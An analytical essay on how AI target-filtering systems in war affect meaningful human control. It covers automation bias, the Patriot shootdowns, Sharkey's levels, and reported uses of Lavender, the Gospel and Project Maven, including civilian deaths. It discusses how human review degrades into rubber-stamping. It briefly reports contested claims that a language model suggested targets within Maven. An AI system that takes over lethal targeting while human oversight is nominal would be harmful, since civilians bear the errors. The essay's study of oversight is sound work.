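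Real filters may also be right more often than the advice in these experiments. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with software that was consistently highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. If the same is true of targeting filters, improving a filter would reduce its false alarms but make operators more likely to approve those that remain.

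### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot, an American air-defence system, shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Sharkey and Cummings both mistakenly date these cases to a war in 2004. Patriot's computer classifies the objects its radar tracks. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to authorise each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. Patriot is a weapon, not just a target-filtering system, but its crews also had to accept or reject a machine's classification with little time to decide.

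Early on 23 March, local time, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both crew members. The computer had classified the aircraft as a radar-homing (anti-radiation) missile flying straight at the battery. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) says the battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Cummings writes that Patriot operators had ten seconds to veto a computer's solution.

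The crew had almost nothing to check the classification against. The battery queried the Tornado's transponder, which had a fault and did not reply. A second identification signal might have worked, but the battery had not received the codes for it. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

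The army had also trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice with false alarms. If the missile had been real, holding fire could have killed the crew. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators concluded the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules.

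People who had never been near the battery also contributed. Whoever programmed the criteria for anti-radiation missiles had based them on the many types available worldwide, and the British inquiry thought the criteria should have fitted the known threat from Iraq much more closely. A Tornado descending to land met the broad criteria and might not have met narrower ones. Early choices like this are central to the relocation argument, but the inquiry listed this one among eight contributory factors, along with the rules of engagement, the training, the missing communications, the faulty transponder and the route that planners had given the aircraft.

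The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, noted that real targets were rare. In thirty days, Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile. With so many friendly aircraft in view, even a very small error rate could lead to one being shot down. The panel found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, which suited heavy missile attacks but not this war, and recommended giving operators more control.

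After the Tornado was shot down, commanders tried to add a second check before firing. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), an account by an army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, describes how units put their launchers on standby so that nothing could fire until somebody made them ready. On 2 April (the date given in CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet*), radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered the launchers made ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

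The officer had the time and authority to intervene, but either did not know or forgot what the order would do. Extra people did not help. According to a Washington Post story reproduced in the AI Incident Database, operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft for an incoming missile. If three people each accept 30 percent of false alarms, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will accept the same false alarm 2.7 percent of the time (0.3³ = 0.027). If the same false track misleads them all, that figure can rise to 30 percent. Cummings recommends involving as few people as possible in such decisions, because people tend to feel less responsible when they act as a group.

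Hawley is less hopeful than the Defense Science Board about what operators can do. People are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works. An American general described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley thinks a poorly trained crew turns Patriot into a fully automatic system in practice, regardless of the rules. The army has since taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but it has not lengthened their training much, and similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

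Operators can also go wrong by overruling a machine. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed everyone aboard. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Cummings blames the display, which did not show how fast the aircraft's altitude was changing, even though the system had the right data. The crew had to work out the rate by hand and believed that the airliner was descending towards them when it was climbing.

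### Targets that never reach the screen

Both shootdowns in Iraq began with a false alarm, and so did most of the errors in the experiments. In psychology, an error of commission is following a wrong recommendation, and an error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no alert. An error of omission is the closest laboratory equivalent of missing a launcher that scores 0.64 and is never shown to the operator. Kahn and colleagues could not measure such errors because participants could correct an answer only after receiving advice.

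*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a 1998 flight experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones, so practice alone may not prevent them. But a pilot whose computer fails to warn of an engine fault can still find evidence of it on the engine's gauges. An operator who receives only the machine's nominations has no other evidence to check, so no amount of care or training would reveal a launcher the machine didn't nominate.

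An army could find out how much this matters by running an exercise with a known number of launchers, some of which score below the threshold. It could compare how many launchers operators find with only the list and how many they find when they can also search the raw video. Operators who search the video would need many more hours, and the army bought the filter to save those hours.

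## Sharkey's five levels of control applied to filtered targets

Noel Sharkey's scale of human control describes five ways to divide the work between a person and a program. It distinguishes between cases that the same description could fit. One army might give its operators hours to search raw video, while another gives them a list and a minute for each entry, and officers in both could truthfully say that a person approves every target. Sharkey adapted the scale from engineering research on how people supervise machines. Sharkey and Brehm (2014) published an early version in *Losing control of our humanity*. Sharkey (2016) then used the levels in *Staying in the loop* to reframe the debate over autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, partly to make it clearer who is responsible for what.

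### The levels and the reasons for each verdict

The later guidelines by Sharkey give these levels and verdicts:

| Level | Who does what | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | The ideal |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses which to attack | Could be acceptable |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack | Unacceptable |
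| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto the attack | Unacceptable |
| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks it with no person involved | Unacceptable |

At level 1, the person knows the target area at the time of the attack and can react if something has changed since planning. They also have time to consider what the target is, whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and whom else the attack might harm.

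Level 2 could be acceptable if the person deliberates in the same way about the targets on the list. Sharkey and Brehm want the person to ask whether "all (or indeed any)" of them are permissible, so the person must be free to choose none. Sharkey is especially wary of ranked lists, because people tend to take the top entry unless they have the time and attention to think.

Sharkey rejects level 3 because of automation bias, citing the US Navy missile experiment. But the students in that experiment chose from a table marked with the computer's ranking. That is closer to level 2 with a ranked list, so the experiment is weak evidence for drawing the line between levels 2 and 3. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* objects to deferring to a machine for a different reason, that it interferes with the operator's duty to exercise judgment. That objection would still apply if the filter were nearly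 always right.

At level 4, the attack goes ahead unless somebody vetoes it within a short time. Sharkey thinks this undermines the legal presumptions that protect civilians and leaves no time for doubt, as with the Patriot crews in 2003.

The guidelines give no reason against level 5 weapons beyond repeating the definition, that such a weapon selects and attacks targets by itself. In 2014, Sharkey and Brehm had argued that recognition software could tell a tank from a truck only in open ground such as a desert, and that better software still could not judge whether an attack was permissible. Image recognition has improved greatly since then, which weakens their first reason but not their second.

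### Fast reasoning and missing evidence

Sharkey bases his verdicts on a common distinction in psychology between two kinds of reasoning. People use fast, automatic reasoning for routine tasks such as riding a bicycle, and slower, deliberate reasoning for decisions such as those in diplomacy. Automatic reasoning starts first, and people can override it by deliberating. But deliberation takes attention and memory, and stress or hurry easily disrupts it.

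Sharkey draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman to describe four habits of fast reasoning that are dangerous in targeting. People settle ambiguous cases at once and feel no doubt. They invent causes and intentions, so someone who sees men loading muckrakes onto a truck may conclude that they are loading rifles. They tend to believe what a computer suggests and then look for confirmation. They also build a story from the evidence in front of them without asking what is missing, which Kahneman calls "what you see is all there is".

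The last habit is the most relevant to filters. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, apply it to machine-made target lists. An operator can easily see the listed targets but has to work to find reasons to reject one or to think of another course of action. They add that the machine's suggestion may act as an anchor, keeping the operator's conclusion close to it.

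An experiment that didn't involve machines shows how strong the habit can be. In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) asked 1,261 people in the United States whether a school that was running out of water should merge with another. One group read three arguments for merging, three against and a neutral point. Everyone else read the neutral point and only one side's three arguments.

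People who read only one side felt as adequately informed and as competent to decide as the full-information group did. They were also slightly more confident, at 71 on a 100-point scale against 65. In the full-information group, 55 percent recommended merging, compared with about 88 percent of those who read only the case for it and about 23 percent of those who read only the case against.

Half of the one-sided readers then read the missing arguments. Gehlbach and colleagues had expected them to keep their first answer, but about a third changed it, which brought support for merging close to the level in the full-information group.

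Unlike these readers, who had no reason to suspect that an article about a school left out half the arguments, an operator knows that a filter leaves things out, and that may help. *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions*, a study of how people respond to incomplete messages, notes that alerting people to missing information has reduced this kind of error. But a general warning would not tell the operator that half the farms in the district are laying irrigation pipe. The school experiment suggests that showing people the missing evidence can correct much of the error, but an operator can see that evidence only if somebody has kept it and made it available.

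### Five conditions

Sharkey ends the guidelines with five conditions for meaningful human control. A commander or operator should:

1. be fully aware of the situation in the target area, and its context, when starting a specific attack;
2. be able to notice and react to changes since the planning, such as a target that is no longer legitimate;
3. take an active part in the thinking behind the attack;
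4. have enough time to deliberate on the nature of the target, the necessity and appropriateness of attacking it, and the likely harm to others;
5. have a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly.

Sharkey describes level 1 in almost the same words, so a level 2 arrangement passes only if the person choosing from the list knows and thinks as much as a person at level 1 would.

### Three arrangements on the scale

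Three hypothetical teams show how the scale applies to filters. Each has four people who work eight hours a day, for a total of 1,920 minutes a day.

The first team treats the filter as a source of leads. It gets four a day, and one person spends a full working day on each. Team members request a new drone pass, call the patrol that knows the road, and write their own case for or against an attack. They also follow up leads from elsewhere. This is level 1 or close to it, because Sharkey's definition requires deliberation before the attack but does not restrict where the first lead comes from.

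The second team gets a list of 24 vehicles each morning, and its commander can attack only a few of them. The team has 80 minutes for each vehicle, compares the files side by side and may recommend attacking none. This arrangement is level 2 and would probably satisfy Sharkey.

The third team gets 480 target nominations a day, one at a time, and must approve or reject each one in about four minutes. This is level 3 control. The operator who mistook irrigation pipes for launch rails after watching two minutes of video was also working at level 3.

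The one-line definitions are not enough to sort the teams. In the first team, too, a program selects a vehicle and a person must approve it before any attack, which fits the wording of level 3. The team belongs at level 1 because of what its members do between the selection and the approval. Placing an arrangement on the scale therefore requires looking at how people spend their time, and the five conditions are a better guide to that than the definitions.

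### How rising volume changes the level

Suppose each filter begins to nominate ten times as many vehicles and none of the teams gets more people.

| Team | Time for each vehicle before | Time for each vehicle after | Level on paper | Likely level in practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investigates leads | 8 hours | 48 minutes | 1 | 1 for a few vehicles, or 3 for all |
| Compares a list | 80 minutes | 8 minutes | 2 | 3 |
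| Confirms nominations | 4 minutes | 24 seconds | 3 | 3, with hardly any checking |

The second team loses more than time in the drop from 80 minutes to 8, because its work depends on comparing vehicles. A person can keep 24 files roughly in mind but not 240, so the sensible way to get through the longer list is to start at the top and decide on each vehicle separately. The team is then confirming single nominations, even though its screen still shows a list and its written procedure has not changed.

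Habit can lead to the same result even without a rise in volume. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (2019) imagines an officer who must respond quickly to a large, slow aircraft that identifies itself as civilian but seems to be approaching to attack. If a system lists the officer's options, the officer may study the list the first few times, but will simply pick the top option once it has been right often enough. Time pressure makes this worse. Wood and colleagues add that the way a system presents its recommendations can predispose people to accept them, even when the whole decision is formally theirs.

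The first team could instead keep investigating four leads a day and let the other 36 lapse, so that every attack would still follow a full investigation. But somebody would have to choose the four. If the software sorts leads by score and the team starts at the top, the ranking determines which vehicles people look at. The commander would also have to accept leaving nine-tenths of the filter's output unused, which would be hard for one who wanted the filter to find more targets.

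Rising volume thus reduces the level of control mainly when commanders expect people to keep up with it. Amoroso and colleagues distinguish between an inherent shortage of time, as when a nuclear missile would land within 30 minutes, and an induced shortage, which superiors create by making people work at the machine's pace. Commanders can reverse an induced shortage because they chose to create it. Amoroso and colleagues also doubt that faster software gives people more time to think, because people have to check its output.

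Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for a moratorium until, among other things, meaningful human control covers speed and scale, which means keeping systems "within the cognitive capacities of users". To check this, inspectors would need more than the written procedure. They would need records of how long operators spent on each vehicle, whether they opened other sources, and how often they passed over the top entry. A team that always chose the top entry might still be deliberating carefully about a well-ranked list, so inspectors would also have to put a known false alarm at the top and see whether anyone caught it.

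### What the scale does not measure

Sharkey's scale measures only the last exchange between person and program. Suppose two operators each get a list of 24 vehicles and have 80 minutes per vehicle. The first operator's filter was trained on pictures from many regions and has a threshold of 0.80, while the second operator's filter was trained on pictures of one desert base and has a threshold of 0.65. Both operators work at level 2, although the second operator's list will probably include far more farm lorries.

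In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf (2025) divides the earlier work into stages. People first decide which class of persons or objects they may lawfully attack. Then, before any sorting begins, they choose a method for separating potential targets from everything else and the features to sort by. Wolf argues that attackers can reduce the risk to civilians at every stage, and that the debate about precautions has focused on the operator. If designers began to count prepaid phones as a sign of a "suspected fighter", many more civilians might end up on the list, but the level of control on Sharkey's scale would not change.

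Engineers who study automation in general divide it into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine can do most of the work in one stage and little in another. All three invented teams rely heavily on a machine for the first two stages and differ mainly in the third. Sharkey's levels describe only the last two stages.

Sharkey designed the scale for weapons, and the diplomats who discussed them often focused on the weapon too. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, quote Estonia and Finland, which told the other states that "the most critical point" was the final interaction before a weapon delivers force. This focus is reasonable for a shell that picks its own target, but a filter does much of the selection before that point.

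### Whether full awareness fills the gap

Sharkey's first condition, that the operator has full awareness of the district, might seem to make up for this. Such an operator would know about the launcher that scored 0.64 and never appeared on the list, and why so many lorries are carrying pipe. The designers' filter settings would then hardly matter.

But an operator who knew all that would not need a filter. Armies adopted filters because nobody could look at all the data, so on this reading the condition rules out nearly every use of them, perhaps including the first team's careful investigations.

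The condition can be read more modestly, since it requires awareness "of the target area" at the time of "a specific attack", which could mean the surroundings of one nominated vehicle. An operator can get that awareness from a new drone pass and a call to the patrol. These checks would catch many false alarms, including those caused by a badly defined target class or a low threshold. Meeting the first condition would therefore let the operator correct many of the designers' mistakes about the vehicles on the list.

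It does much less about the vehicles left off the list. Suppose a launcher parked beside houses scores 0.83, while another, under a net in an empty field, scores 0.62 and stays off the list. The operator knows everything about the houses and approves the attack, unaware of the launcher in the field, which the army could have destroyed without endangering anyone. Sharkey and Brehm wanted a person at level 2 to select the target whose destruction was likely to cause the least civilian harm, a requirement missing from Sharkey's later guidelines. The operator in this example could apply that requirement only to the listed targets.

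A similar problem arises if a filter works well in one part of a district and poorly in another. Every approval may be correct, yet nearly all the attacks, with their risk to bystanders, will fall on people in the part where it works well. An operator who studies each target thoroughly may never notice this imbalance.

The readers who saw only half the arguments about the school were sure they knew enough, and an operator could make the same mistake in good faith. Someone else would therefore have to judge whether the operator's awareness was full, by comparing what the operator saw with what the sensors recorded.

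### Amoroso and Tamburrini's revision

Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini keep Sharkey's levels, with small changes to levels 4 and 5, but they do not judge each level the same way for every weapon. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control* (2020), they argue that human control must catch malfunctions before they harm civilians, keep someone accountable, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions about people's lives and property.

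They would require control at level 1 or 2 for every weapon by default. States could agree on if-then rules for exceptions, based on the mission, the place and how the machine works. Level 4 might be enough for a purely defensive anti-rocket system, such as Israel's Iron Dome, because waiting for someone to approve each shot would endanger the people it protects. Level 3 might be enough at sea where there are no civilians, or for targets that people chose in advance, since the operator only has to confirm that nothing has changed. Level 5 is incompatible with meaningful control unless the area and time are so narrow that every targeting decision can reliably be traced to a person. A machine that learns its criteria, or circles for hours looking for targets, should require more human control.

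Amoroso and Tamburrini wrote these rules for weapons, but one can try applying them to filters. A filter that looks for warships on an empty stretch of ocean might need only level 3. A filter that uses a learned model to score people in a town as "suspected fighters" would need level 1 or 2. Setting different levels is better than setting one for both, because the number of civilians a filter will score depends partly on where it is used. Where there are hardly any civilian ships, even the error rates in the earlier example of 10,000 vehicles would produce few false alarms.

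However, the default does little to restrain filters. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe level 2 as limiting the machine to the role of "adviser and decision support system". Almost any filter that produces a list already has that role, so an army could meet the strictest standard by accurately describing the filter it already uses.

The exception for targets chosen in advance is also weaker than it looks, because it assumes that people made the real decision at the planning stage. If a filter nominated the target then and a hurried operator approved it, the later operator confirms a decision that nobody made with much care. Two quick approvals could therefore satisfy the exception without the proper deliberation it depends on.

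Amoroso and Tamburrini's design requirements go further than Sharkey's levels. They want a system to explain its suggestions in understandable terms and to give operators access to the information it used. In a footnote, they also recommend sensors that extend what a person can see, alongside sensors whose software infers what is there. For a filter, that would mean keeping the plain video available beside the marked boxes, so that an operator could find the launcher under the net. The explanations would help less with that launcher, because the software would explain only the vehicles it nominated, and it did not nominate this one.

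In a 2026 paper that directly addresses decision support, Amoroso and colleagues, including the legal scholar Diego Mauri, argue that a person who formally takes the final decision may provide only "a procedural façade of control". Their new condition, which has no levels, is that people must be in a position to check what the machine has inferred, reach an informed judgment about its recommendations, foresee the likely effects of acting on them, and filter its advice. The operators with 24 seconds for each vehicle would not meet this condition, whatever level the army assigned to their work.

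Whether the condition covers omissions depends on what counts as an inference. A score of 0.62 that keeps a vehicle off the list is also a machine's inference, and an operator could check such scores if the software showed a sample of them. Amoroso and colleagues do not discuss omissions, and their examples are false alarms, such as a warning of nuclear missiles that nobody launched. But they ask armed forces to define who is responsible for what in design and deployment as well as in operations. For a filter, that would include whoever chose the 0.65 threshold.

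## Who made which choice in systems used in war

Armed forces seldom reveal who chose a filter's threshold or other settings. Most of what outsiders know about filters used in war comes from journalists citing unnamed officers and officials. The militaries involved deny some of these reports and decline to comment on much of the rest. The fullest accounts are of the war in Gaza, where officers said their colleagues lowered a threshold during the fighting.

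### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the Israeli army reportedly used two filters to find targets in Gaza. The Gospel picked out buildings, and Lavender picked out people. The journalist Yuval Abraham described them in *A mass assassination factory* (2023) and *Lavender* (2024), written for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call.

The army's website said in November 2023 that the Gospel makes recommendations to an analyst, and that the goal is a complete match between the recommendation and the analyst's own identification. The match would be complete if the system were always right or if the analyst always agreed with it. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the machine produced 100 in one day during the war of May 2021. A former intelligence officer told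 Abraham that somebody looks over each target before an attack but need not spend long on it. Outsiders do not know who chose the Gospel's data, its classes of building or its threshold.

Abraham's account of Lavender is more detailed and relies on six unnamed intelligence officers who served during the war. They said the program used data from mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million people to rate almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Army data scientists had trained it on known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad to find people who resembled them. A 2021 book by the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit gives examples of features such a program could treat as suspicious, including frequent changes of phone or address.

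Lavender's training data defined "Hamas operatives" too loosely from the start, according to one officer who had worked with the data scientists. The officer objected that they had included civil defence workers among the examples. The other sources said that Lavender also flagged police officers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

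Intelligence staff changed the threshold during the war. One officer said that on days without enough high-rated targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that superiors shouted at staff to bring them more. The number of people on the list therefore changed constantly, reaching about 37,000 at its peak. The staff acted as designers when they lowered the threshold under pressure from their commanders, and they did not need a company engineer to do it.

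According to the officers, the army allowed staff to adopt Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, after checking a random sample of several hundred names by hand. The sample suggested that Lavender was right about a person's link to Hamas 90 percent of the time. If that rate had held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 would have had no such link. The true number could well be higher, because a sample checked at one threshold does not give the error rate at a lower one. Nor is everyone with a link to Hamas a fighter.

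Before authorising a strike, an officer typically spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that pace, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days. The check could catch some errors, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks and a woman on the list had to be a mistake. But it could not show that a man was a civil defence worker or had bought a used phone.

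Senior commanders also made choices that no filter setting could determine. The officers said that after 7 October the army began to treat every Hamas fighter, rather than only senior figures, as a target for assassination. They also said that in the first weeks it accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior fighter. Staff often attacked people at home, after another program alerted them that the target had arrived.

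The Israeli military denied much of this. It said it does not use artificial intelligence to identify terrorists or predict whether somebody is one, and called information systems "merely tools for analysts in the target identification process." It told the Guardian that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people who may be attacked. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and it said it assesses expected civilian harm separately for each strike.

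Part of the denial is hard to reconcile with what an Israeli officer said earlier. In a 2023 talk at Tel Aviv University, which the Guardian reported the following year, a colonel in the signals intelligence unit described software that starts from a group's known members and finds the others. The colonel also stressed that people make the decisions. But the statement about directives can be true even if everything the officers said is true, because it describes what the army tells analysts to do, while the officers described what they did.

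If the officers are right, once the threshold was set, nobody had a serious chance to save a man Lavender had wrongly flagged, unless the strike failed or a commander thought the bomb too expensive. If the army is right, an analyst investigated each person and could have rejected any of them. The two sides disagree about what happened, so people who agree on what meaningful human control requires could still reach opposite verdicts on Lavender.

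### How Maven went from video to targeting

Much less is known about the settings of Project Maven, the American program from 2017, though journalists have described several strikes connected with it. Colonel Drew Cukor of the US Marine Corps, who led the project, had served in Afghanistan and seen poor intelligence lead to wrongly identified targets and needless deaths. In *Rules of engagement*, a review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, Cullen (2026) writes that Cukor set two conditions for using AI in war: people would still make the final decisions about targets, and the laws of war would apply to AI as they do to other methods. Cukor first wanted the software for intelligence, although better intelligence would inevitably be used for targeting. By Cullen's account, the team mainly hoped to save soldiers' lives and seems to have given less attention to civilians.

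Google was Project Maven's first technology partner but left in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir, an American data company, took over. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) counts both the detection algorithms and Maven Smart System as parts of the project, and an army can use either without the other. In a report that "Maven" had a part in a strike, the name may therefore refer to a model that found a vehicle or to the program in which staff planned an attack on a target they already had.

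The first generation of detection models was less than 30 percent accurate in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 percent, according to Manson, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). Trajectory Magazine reported a far higher figure for the first combat trials, which may also be correct if those trials took place on more familiar ground or measured accuracy differently.

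In 2026 the US deputy secretary of defense wrote to Pentagon leaders that Maven Smart System would become a program of record, which gives it a regular place in the military budget. Nobody outside the government knows how many strikes Maven has supported.

### Barisha, Syria, 2019

Maven's detection models played a part in one strike that journalists can describe in some detail. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a farm labourer named Barakat home from an olive press when helicopters attacked their vehicle. The friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, died. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

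Most American surveillance that night was focused on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander then called in the attack. Shabibi takes this from Manson's book, which revealed Maven's role seven years after the raid, and combines it with what Barakat had told the American broadcaster NPR.

As far as anyone knows, the software correctly detected a vehicle. Maven's developers had chosen the class "vehicle", which left the commander to decide whether the people in this one were a threat to the soldiers at the compound. It is not known what the commander saw besides the detection, how long the decision took, whether anyone else reviewed the picture, or what the threshold was.

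Without Maven, though, the commander might not have known that the vehicle was there. The software therefore strongly influenced who died, even if it left the judgement entirely to a person. Unlike the launcher that scores 0.64 and never reaches the operator's screen, the three men at Barisha came up for a decision because the software detected something that people had overlooked. Better detection can save civilians if someone uses it to notice a family near a target. It can also bring more civilians to the attention of a commander who has little time and good reason to expect an enemy.

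The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. The Pentagon opened a second review after an investigation by NPR but never released the results. If the military has evidence that the men were fighters, that evidence would show that the commander judged correctly. Either way, a machine detected the vehicle, and then a person decided to attack it.

### Somalia before and after Maven

A single raid is weak evidence of how a filter affects a whole campaign. In November 2026 Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, and the news site The Intercept published Shabibi's analysis of American strikes in Somalia. The analysis compares Airwars' records for the two years before December 2017 with those for the two years after. Manson had reported that Maven arrived that month at Baledogle, an airbase where American special forces were stationed.

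Bot Mutiny gives the figures from The Intercept's version:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. Before Maven, Airwars counted at least 25 civilian deaths in 64 strikes, or 0.39 per strike. At that rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 correspond to the increase in strikes and 19 to the increase in deaths per strike. Maven was meant partly to find more targets and speed up attacks, so the software may have contributed to the increase in strikes too.

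The change in the share of harmful strikes, from one in seven of 64 strikes (about 9) to one in five of 153 (about 31), is weaker evidence. With numbers this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large roughly a quarter of the time. The figures also did not show the improvement that advocates of AI had predicted, and Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

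The counts depend on local reports. When Airwars first published its Somalia data, The Intercept (2020) explained that the group grades a claim of civilian harm as "fair" if two or more credible sources support it. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, a page with totals since 2007, counts a minimum of 91 civilian deaths with a "fair" grade or American confirmation. The minimums in the new analysis add up to 104 in four years, so it probably includes less well-supported claims, unless Airwars has since revised its grades. American forces have confirmed only five civilian deaths. Airwars' data can mislead people about the course of the American campaign if they use it without its caveats, according to an article in Hiiraan Online, a Somali news site.

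Other things changed at the same time. In March 2017, President Donald Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military began to use private contractors more. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the deaths from each. The designation came about eight months before Maven, so part of the "before" period already fell under the looser rules. Comparing only those eight months with the period after December 2017 would at least hold the rules constant, but the earlier period would then include very few strikes.

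In 2018 an American drone strike in Somalia killed a woman and a child. A Pentagon inquiry acknowledged their deaths and found that those involved had followed standard procedures, according to an article republished by the Pulitzer Center (2023). The strike came after Maven arrived at Baledogle, but that does not show that anyone used Maven for it. The Pentagon rarely reveals which strikes involved AI, and The Intercept calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

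Maven's developers trained its first models on thousands of hours of drone video from Somalia, so they chose at least some of the training data. Colin Carroll, who was responsible for integrating Maven, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars. Manson writes that mistakes there carried lower operational risks. The people who decided to try out an early model there were also designers of a kind, and they chose a place where its failures would cause the military less trouble, though not necessarily less harm to civilians.

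Manson and Cullen disagree about how to treat rules like those that changed in 2017. Manson argues that blaming policy choices about targets and acceptable deaths shifts responsibility away from the people who design and use the AI. Cullen thinks the two are not separate, because designers and users choose the settings under a policy. In Somalia, however, the president and military leaders could loosen the strike rules without anyone changing Maven's settings. An investigator would need to know about both the rules and the settings, and could then ask whether more of the harm came from what the software found or from what commanders were allowed to attack.

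When asked about the findings, Palantir said that Maven's "superior technology" was critical to deterrence and to protecting civilians in war. It did not address individual strikes in Somalia, where Maven arrived before Palantir had replaced Google.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab and the ground beside it. A United Nations mission counted 157 dead, most of them children, and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

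The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Amnesty International analyzed satellite images and found that a wall was built between them sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to Air Force Times. The school had its own website by the time of the war.

American military intelligence still classified the site as part of the base. *Провал разведки и технологий* ("Failure of intelligence and technology"; Kalinin, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on officials familiar with the Pentagon's internal inquiry. An intelligence analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them, but in a system not connected to the main database that targeting staff used. The people who maintained that database never added the information. They and whoever left the two systems unconnected thus decided what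 a planner would see in 2026, perhaps without realising it.

The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays CNN's account from three sources. They said the Pentagon's target-development software contained alerts telling users to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officials repeatedly ignored them for "expediency", which contributed directly to the strike. If this account is accurate, the software's designers had foreseen the danger of outdated intelligence and tried to guard against it.

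According to Kalinin, some staff at US Central Command, which ran the war, assumed that Maven Smart System would automatically detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. But a program that displays many sources together does not necessarily compare their dates. The command's civilian-harm team might also have caught the mistake, but nobody from the team checked the site. The Pentagon had cut such teams by about 90 percent, leaving one person out of ten at Central Command.

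Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that reviewers who had only the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. This is consistent with CNN's report if one official overrode a warning about the file's age, and so knew the file might be wrong, and other people then reviewed it without seeing the warning. Comparing an old satellite image with a current one would still have shown the new wall and separate entrance, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison.

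Reports conflict about what the software did. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. That could mean that a model detected and scored something there, or only that the program retrieved an entry from the old database. In the second case, no threshold was involved, and people had made the decisive classification years earlier. Both readings are consistent with how Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described Maven's work in the war. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, he said that Maven combined intelligence into one picture of the battlefield, found the unit best placed to hit a given target and suggested how to carry out the attack.

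Press accounts also differ over Claude, a language model made by Anthropic that worked inside Maven. The Decoder repeats a claim that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) writes that Claude does not create targets directly but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. According to heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, a chatbot apparently had no decisive role in choosing the school as a target. Nobody has shown that the school was among the targets Claude reportedly suggested, so the first-day figure is not evidence about the school.

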